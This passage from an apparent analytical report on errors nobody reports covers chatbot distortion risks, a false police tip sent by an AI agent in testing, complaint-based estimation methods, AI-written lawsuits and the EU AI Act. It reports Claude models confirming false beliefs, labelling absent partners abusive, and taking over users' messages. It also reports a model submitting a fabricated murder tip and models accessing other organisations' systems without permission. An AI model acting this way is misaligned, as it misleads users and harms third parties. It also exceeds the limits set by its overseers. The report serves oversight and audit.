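- *Reality distortion* is the risk that a user comes to believe something false, for example because Claude confirms that the government is watching her.
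- *Value judgement distortion* is the risk that Claude's moral verdicts replace the user's own, as when it declares her partner toxic and tells her to leave.
- *Action distortion* is the risk that Claude takes over personal decisions, such as by writing every message that the user sends to someone he is dating.

The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A smaller Claude model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The software grouped similar cases and summarized them without identifying anyone. Severe reality distortion, the most common severe risk, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared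 with less than 1% of those about software development.

These are risks, and most of the users may have come to no harm. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found these signs for reality distortion in about one conversation in 2,100 and for action distortion in about one in 5,600. The true figures are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message a week later rarely goes back to tell the chatbot.

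To see how users felt about risky conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in the risky conversations with the share in all rated conversations.

| Type of conversation | Thumbs-up ratings compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions | Higher |
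| Signs of actual reality distortion | Higher |
| Signs of actual value judgement distortion | Much lower |
| Signs of actual action distortion | Much lower |

People who showed regret gave low ratings, and people who had accepted a false belief gave high ones. We would expect this if users report only the errors they recognise. Someone who believes Claude's false claim that her colleagues are plotting against her doesn't see an error to report, and may feel that somebody has finally taken her seriously.

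Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They recognised actual action distortion largely from expressions of regret, and a person who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. They recognised false beliefs partly from grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". The higher ratings for merely risky conversations are less affected by this, so they are better evidence that developers can't rely on ratings to reveal problems.

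Even that result needs some care, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and a user may have liked the rest of it. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. Asking Claude to draft a difficult message can also be sensible, and then the thumbs-up is deserved. Another Claude model rated the risk, and the check on its accuracy was lenient. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement, and the analysis of user ratings depends on the distinction between them.

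Suppose nevertheless that the pattern holds. In an invented sample of 10,000 rated conversations, 500 are risky and get 85% thumbs-up, while the other 9,500 get 80%. Users then give a thumbs-down to 75 risky conversations and 1,900 others. Only 3.8% of the thumbs-down conversations are risky, compared with 5% of the whole sample, so an employee looking for this kind of harm would do slightly better to read conversations picked at random than to read only the complaints.

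Developers can also misread trends in ratings. The share of risky conversations in the rated sample rose during the year, particularly from around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that Claude improved. If a better model gives people less reason to complain about plain failures, a larger share of the remaining feedback will come from personal conversations. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are risky and 400 concern plain failures. If the failures fall to 100 and nothing else changes, the total falls to 700, and the risky share rises from 5% to 7.1% even though there are still only 50 risky conversations.

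Training a chatbot on user ratings can lead to the problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o, but it doesn't always. Developers often score a chatbot's answers with a *preference model*, software trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used the preference model to choose among them. Answers that took over the user's judgement were about as common after this selection as before it. The preference model had also been trained to score answers for honesty and harmlessness, which may explain why it didn't favour these answers as strongly as the raw ratings would suggest. But it didn't reliably reject them either, so a developer could not have relied on it to remove the problem.

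### People who never used the chatbot

A conversation can also harm someone who isn't part of it. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues considered at risk of reality distortion were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. In those they considered at risk of value judgement distortion, Claude often called a partner or relative manipulative, abusive or narcissistic after hearing only the user's side. Some users ended relationships based on these judgements.

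If the verdict is wrong, much of the harm falls on the partner, who never sees the conversation. He has no thumbs-down button and probably doesn't know that a chatbot was involved. The user could report the error but may be grateful for the advice. By contrast, someone wrongly refused a benefit at least gets a notice and usually has a right to appeal.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on websites and other systems, can affect strangers more directly. In a test run by Anthropic, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for information from the public. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model submitted a false tip. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it claimed to recall seeing someone in the area at the time who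 matched the description.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Nobody. The police system marks the tip as spam and does not forward it to investigators. |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the tip, 72 days after the model sent it. |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police, who then find the tip in their records. |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report on this and other cases. |

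Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs. The test had no user who could complain, and the police had not seen the message because a spam filter caught it. The filter prevented any harm to the investigation but also removed the only chance that somebody outside Anthropic would notice.

That chance was small anyway. If a detective had read the tip, she would have seen a vague message, apparently from a member of the public, and the police presumably get many that lead nowhere. She would have had little reason to suspect that a company had sent it as a test. In a worse case, an innocent person who fit the description might have had to answer questions without ever learning why.

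The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time, but after learning of it, the company took another nine days to tell the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the department's reminder that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

The tip was one of several incidents on real websites, some of them US government sites, that the company disclosed that day. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the incidents' effect as minimal and says the company notified each agency involved. The report does not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't easily ask the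 organisations whether they had noticed anything or agree that the effect was minimal.

Unlike a detective or a deceived partner, an AI developer can search transcripts, the step-by-step records of what its models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that such searches are useful but limited. It covers four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts.

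That scan had left out some relevant transcripts. Anthropic discovered the gap in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

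Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. In the January case, it could not have done so for at least seven months, because it did not know about the case. Records help strangers only if the developer searches them and tells the people affected, which is the developer's choice where no incident-reporting law requires it.

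## Estimating the errors that nobody reports

Searching millions of transcripts, as Anthropic did, works only for someone who holds the records and knows what to look for. Most operators and regulators rely more on complaints, but the number of complaints depends on both the error rate and the probability that an error is reported. To estimate how many errors occurred, they need a second piece of information, which can come from repeat reports of the same fault, a random audit, a second list of errors, or test cases with known answers.

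### Repeat reports to New York's 311 service

New Yorkers report local problems, including dangerous street trees, to 311, the hotline that the Comptroller's test callers tried. A neighbourhood that reports few dangerous trees may have few of them, or its residents may be slow to report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to distinguish these two explanations without counting the trees.

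They used 223,416 requests about street trees that the public made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. When the city's parks department inspects a tree, it records which other requests concern the same problem. The first report shows that the problem exists. From that moment, the researchers count further reports until the city inspects or repairs the tree, or until 100 days have passed. If people report independently and at a steady rate, then:

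reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ days counted

average wait for the first report = 1 ÷ reporting rate

The city wants to know how long it takes for someone to first report a fallen branch, but it can't observe this because nobody recorded when the branch fell. If reports come in at a steady rate, the average wait from the fall to the first report is the same as the average wait from the first report to the second, which the city can observe.

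In an invented example, every fallen branch stays on the ground for ten days, whether or not anybody reports it.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Fallen branches (unknown to the city) | 100 | 150 |
| Branches with at least one report | 95 | 95 |
| Repeat reports | 205 | 55 |
| Days from first report to removal, all branches together | 683 | 552 |
| Reporting rate (repeats ÷ days) | 0.30 a day | 0.10 a day |
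| Chance that a branch gets a report within ten days | 95% | 63% |
| Estimated branches (95 ÷ that chance) | 100 | 150 |

A map of reported branches would show no difference between the districts. The repeats reveal that people in A report three times as readily, so B must have more branches that nobody mentioned. Simply averaging the reports per reported branch would give 3.2 in A and 1.6 in B, which understates the difference, because branches without any report are missing from the average. Starting the count after the first report avoids this. (The last row also requires knowing how long an unreported branch stays on the ground. Liu and colleagues estimate delays, which don't require it.)

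In New York, the researchers found that similar problems waited about twice as long for a first report in Queens as in Manhattan.

| Problem with an average-sized tree | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, high risk | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots damaging a sewer or pavement | 111 days | 221 days |

Smaller areas differed more, and some neighbourhoods reported three times as quickly as others. Reporting was faster in areas with denser populations, higher incomes, and larger shares of graduates and white residents, though each association was modest by itself. The city's response added to the gap. It dealt with the most dangerous problems within about two days of their occurrence in Manhattan and about 14 days in Queens.

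Raw counts would not have shown this. Manhattan had the fewest reports per incident (1.12) and Brooklyn the most (1.67), yet the model estimates that Manhattan had the highest reporting rate and Brooklyn the lowest. One reason is that inspectors typically reached a tree within 2.3 days of the first report in Manhattan and 8.7 in Brooklyn, so Manhattan's residents had less time to send a second report.

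Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit the city on 4 August 2020, allowed a direct check because the researchers knew roughly when the trees had fallen. They sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, and the groups' average predicted and actual delays were strongly correlated (0.88). For single incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore useful for comparing neighbourhoods or types of problem, but not for estimating how long one particular tree went unreported. The main model also assumes that about two-thirds of incidents could never draw a second report, for example because someone had asked for routine pruning. A version without this assumption gave similar results.

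Liu and colleagues say the method suits public problems, which different people come across independently, but does not easily handle private ones such as bed bugs in a flat. A wrong benefit decision is private because only one household gets the letter. A software fault that affects thousands of users is closer to a public problem such as a fallen tree, and the researchers suggest bug reports as another use for the method.

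The faults in Claude show how an estimate based on repeated complaints could go wrong. Engineers could not tell at first which complaints concerned the same fault, so they could not have counted repeats. Users also read each other's complaints online. A widely shared post would produce a burst of repeats, which would make users look quick to report faults and make the estimate of unreported faults too low. The data also leave out any fault that nobody ever reports.

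### A random audit

Auditing randomly chosen decisions avoids assumptions about who complains. Suppose that an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year. People contest 2,000 of them, and reviewers find that 500 of those were wrong. The agency then checks 400 of the 98,000 uncontested decisions at random and finds 32 errors, or 8%. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 400) = 2.7 percentage points

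The error rate among uncontested decisions is therefore probably between 5.3% and 10.7%, or roughly 5,200 to 10,400 errors. After adding the 500 errors that people contested successfully, the agency can conclude that people challenged between 4.6% and 8.7% of its wrong decisions. Appeal data alone left a far wider range for Medicare Advantage, from about one denial in ten to nearly all denials.

The margin of error depends on the number of files checked, here 400, and hardly at all on whether the agency made 100,000 decisions or ten million. Halving the margin would take 1,600 files. Rare errors are harder to detect. If an auditor checks 300 files and finds nothing wrong, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion in about one Claude conversation in 1,300, and a random sample of 400 conversations would contain no cases about three times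 in four. An operator can check a larger share of the cases that look risky, as long as it weights the results to account for this and also samples the other cases, since otherwise the audit would find errors only where the operator already expected them.

Auditors make mistakes too. In New York's hiring audit, two offices checked the same companies and reached very different results. An auditor who reads the same incomplete file as the original decision-maker will probably miss the same errors.

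### Two lists of errors

An agency without the money for an audit may still have two separate sources of error reports, such as its own staff and outside welfare advisers. If the sources are independent:

estimated total = first count × second count ÷ overlap

Suppose staff report 200 wrong decisions, advisers report 150, and 30 appear on both lists. The advisers found 30 of the 200 errors that staff found, or 15%. If their 150 reports are also 15% of all the errors, the total is 1,000. The two lists together contain 320 different errors, which would leave about 680 unreported. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in the next.

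The estimate fails when an error on one list is unusually likely to be on the other. Suppose the true total is again 1,000, but 200 errors are obvious and 800 are hard to see.

| | Obvious | Hard to see | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of errors | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Staff report | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Advisers report | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| On both lists | 96 | 2 | 98 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 600 | 306 |

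Both groups find mostly the obvious errors, so their lists overlap heavily, and the formula gives 306 errors instead of the true 1,000. The agency would believe it knew of most of its errors when it knew of only a quarter. Estimating each kind of error separately gives a total of 800, which is much closer. But the estimate for the hidden errors depends on an overlap of only two cases. If the overlap were one, that estimate would double to 1,200.

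The estimate can also be too high if the overlap between the lists is too small. This happens when advisers stop reporting errors once they hear that staff have reported them, or when the lists lack a common case number and the agency misses some matches. In the first example, finding only ten of the 30 matches would triple the estimate to 3,000.

Too much overlap between lists of errors is probably more common than too little, because some errors are easier for everyone to see. The result is then best read as a minimum. A minimum can still be useful, for example if it shows that at least 300 errors exist when the complaints office has heard of 150.

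### Planted errors

An operator can measure how well reviewers detect errors by adding files with known errors to their normal work, without telling them which ones. Suppose it plants 50 such files and the reviewers catch 35, or 70%. If they also flag 140 real errors in the ordinary files they check, those files probably contain about 200 (140 ÷ 0.7). With only 50 planted files, the margin of error on the 70% is 13 percentage points, so the total could be about 170 to 240.

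Planting errors in files shows how many real errors reviewers miss only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If reviewers find 140 real errors but miss more of the real ones than the planted ones, the estimated total will be too low. If those 140 are only 35% of the real errors, for example, the ordinary files contain 400. People tend to invent errors that they already know about, so copying errors from a past audit helps, but this leaves out the kinds that the audit missed. The operator should also include correct files in the test, because a reviewer who flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

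Planted cases would also have shown whether the Allegheny hotline workers recognised the scores as wrong or just relied on other information, which the hotline data couldn't settle. But an operator can't deliberately show wrong scores about real children, so the files have to be fictitious. They also have to stay inside the organisation, unlike the invented murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police.

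Planting errors can test whether reviewers catch mistakes, but it can't measure how many of the people the decisions are about would notice one, because that would mean sending them wrong decisions on purpose.

### When complaining becomes cheaper

An operator can watch the trend in complaints instead of estimating unreported errors only while the reporting probability stays constant. AI changes that probability by making complaints easier to write. The next example uses the formula for complaints from the beginning of the report, with invented numbers.

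| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate (e) | 5% | 4% |
| Chance that an error leads to a complaint (r) | 10% | 15% |
| Chance that someone contests a correct decision (f) | 1% | 2% |
| Justified complaints | 500 | 600 |
| Unfounded complaints | 950 | 1,920 |
| All complaints | 1,450 | 2,520 |

Errors fall by a fifth but complaints rise by 74%, so a regulator who relied on the number of complaints would investigate an agency that had improved. The overturn rate isn't a reliable measure of errors either. If reviewers make no mistakes, it falls from 34% to 24%, partly because the agency makes fewer errors and partly because more people contest correct decisions. Overloaded reviewers may also spend less time on each case, which would change the rate again.

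Comparing groups within the same period is safer, if AI has made complaining easier by the same amount for both. To measure trends, the operator needs to repeat a random audit each year. Repeat reports could help with public problems, since people who find it easier to report a broken street light will also report it again more often.

### Complaints, appeals and lawsuits written with AI

People started using AI to complain soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints about banks and lenders to the companies and publishes many of them. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) analysed 687,241 of these complaints. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates the share that AI wrote or substantially changed at 15.3% by August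 2023 and 17.7% a year later. The true share may have been higher, because the method can't reliably detect heavily edited AI text.

The best evidence on volume comes from American federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, people without a lawyer accounted for about 11% of cases. By the 2025 financial year, their share had reached 16.8%, and their cases had risen from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The number of cases with lawyers stayed about level.

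The increase was concentrated in types of case where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and hardly appeared in patent or securities cases. This fits the idea that AI made filing easier. Shah and Levy also ran a detector on 1,600 complaints and found AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to it at the same time, so there is no comparison group.

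Results from AI detectors also need careful interpretation. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their detectors with filings that almost certainly came from AI because they cited invented cases. They found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar figure for Santa Clara and San Francisco together, excluding debt collection cases.

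Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, provides evidence on whether such lawsuits succeed. He looked at federal complaints that people had written without a lawyer or a court form, and flagged those with even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and words typical of AI. The table covers complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, and its last three rows include only cases that have ended.

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged |
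|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Plaintiff had a fee waiver | 27.3% | 24.4%* |
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4%* |

*The difference is not statistically significant.*

The flagged complaints cited more law but failed more often. This doesn't show that AI harms a good case, because AI may have led people with weak cases to file when they otherwise would not have. The flag is also imprecise, since some human writing has the same features. The figures for wins are especially uncertain because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment, and the plaintiff won in about three of them. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that it is still "very, very, very rare" for someone without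 a lawyer to win.

More people can win even if the success rate doesn't change. If plaintiffs without lawyers won the same share of their cases when they brought 41,490 as when they brought 23,210, there would be 79% more winners. In the formula, r and f would both have risen. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard can matter to people who lose.

The table also gives some idea of who uses AI. Most of the flagged complaints came from newcomers, which is evidence against a few habitual litigants producing them. There is little sign that AI mainly brings in the poorest plaintiffs. The share of people without lawyers who had a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release, so the growth came largely from people who could pay the filing fee.

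The extra work for courts has grown faster than the number of cases. Shah and Levy counted the entries, such as motions, responses and orders, added to each case file in its first 180 days. By spring 2025, cases without lawyers averaged 23.3 entries, up from 16.9, and the total per court had risen by 158%. The share of cases that courts finished within 180 days stayed about the same. Judges also have to deal with citations to cases that don't exist. The researcher Damien Charlotin had counted more than 1,200 court sanctions for AI-generated errors by April 2026, about 800 of them in the United States, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Some of those sanctioned were lawyers, including one in Oregon whom a court ordered to pay $109,700.

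Evidence on insurance appeals is much weaker. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026), a newsletter for patients, describes people using AI to fight denials. For example, if a state regulator has overturned a similar denial, AI can reuse the regulator's wording in the patient's letter. The newsletter also cites a survey of more than 4,500 working-age Americans with private insurance, in which 21% reported a denial in their family in the past year and about half of those had appealed.

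That is far above the 11.5% appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, but the survey covers different people and different insurance, and respondents may have forgotten the denials they didn't care about. The survey can't show that AI has made appeals more common. No known study compares the success of appeals written with and without AI.

### Whose challenges arrive

Cheaper writing helps only people who know that they have something to complain about. Others depend on somebody complaining for them. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, analysed 43 cases in which people made specific demands of the organisations responsible for an AI system. They found four kinds of challenger:

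- Affected individuals usually act after a clear personal loss. One example is the Air Canada customer whom the airline's chatbot had misled about a fare.
- Public-interest groups support individuals or take up harms that are spread too thinly for any one person to sue over, such as surveillance in the São Paulo metro.
- Unions, professional bodies and groups of employees often object before anything has gone wrong. Google's employees, for instance, protested against its military contracts.
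- Regulators join in when they lack the power or the information to act alone.

The researchers drew the cases from earlier studies, news reports and a public database of AI incidents, which they searched for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "strike". The sample therefore shows that these groups contest AI, but not how often each does. It also leaves out quiet complaints and errors that nobody contested. An operator who counts only individual appeals will miss much of what the other groups know. But a union's objection to a new system isn't evidence of an error rate, because it may concern whether anyone should use the system at all.

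Four disputes ended within the year they began, including those over England's 2020 exam grades and a chatbot run by an American eating disorder charity. In each, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to one decision, and the organisation had an easy alternative. The eating disorder charity at first accused a user of making up her complaint. By contrast, a lawsuit over Idaho's formula for disability care budgets has lasted fourteen years. The state called the formula a trade secret, so the plaintiffs argued that they had no fair way to contest the cuts. They won a settlement in 2017, but the state had not fully carried it out by 2026.

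People are therefore most likely to challenge an error, and to succeed, when it is sudden, visible and easy to blame on someone. Pi and colleagues also found organisations that compensated individuals but left the system unchanged, as the Australian government did with Robodebt. An operator who wants to correct for unreported errors can use the 311 approach and concentrate on checking the places where people report least. New York's parks department was considering extra inspections in neighbourhoods with low reporting rates.

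### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes several duties that should reveal errors. They mostly concern *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used for hiring, public benefits and medical devices. In May, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

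| Provision | Date | Who has to notice something |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may complain to the national authority about a breach of the Act (Article 85) | Since 2 August 2026 | The person complaining |
| Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents (Article 55) | Since 2 August 2025 | The developer |
| Organisations must tell people that a high-risk system helps to decide about them (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 | Nobody, if the organisation complies |
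| People can get an explanation of a harmful decision based on such a system (Article 86) | 2 December 2027, in practice | The decision subject, who has to ask |
| Suppliers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release (Article 72) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, in practice | The supplier, often through its customers |
| Suppliers must report serious incidents with high-risk systems (Article 73) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, in practice | Whoever first links the harm to the system |

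("In practice" is needed because the agreement did not move the dates of Articles 72, 73 and 86 themselves. It postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, and without those the articles have nothing to apply to.)

The right to complain, in Article 85, is the broadest of these provisions and is already in force. But it covers only breaches of the Act, and a decision can be wrong without breaching it. A rejected applicant would have to suspect a breach, such as poor testing of the software by its supplier. The authority must take her complaint into account in its supervision, but it doesn't have to reverse the rejection. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that people need an impartial second look at a decision, with remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule behind it. Article 85 doesn't guarantee the second look or the remedies. EU rules on whistleblowers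 also protect staff who report breaches of the Act.

The right to an explanation will help people who already suspect an error, and the duty to tell people about the system should lead more people to suspect one. An organisation that ignores that duty also keeps people from learning that they can ask for an explanation. New York's hiring law has the same weakness.

Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination. A supplier normally has to report one as soon as it establishes a probable link to its system, and at most 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines start when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so none would start if a hiring tool rejected older applicants for three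 years and nobody compared the age groups.

Monitoring after release could fill this gap, because the Act requires suppliers to actively collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. But it leaves them much freedom in how to do so. The Act does not explicitly require random sampling, so a supplier could check a random sample of its customers' decisions every month or mostly collect what customers send in.
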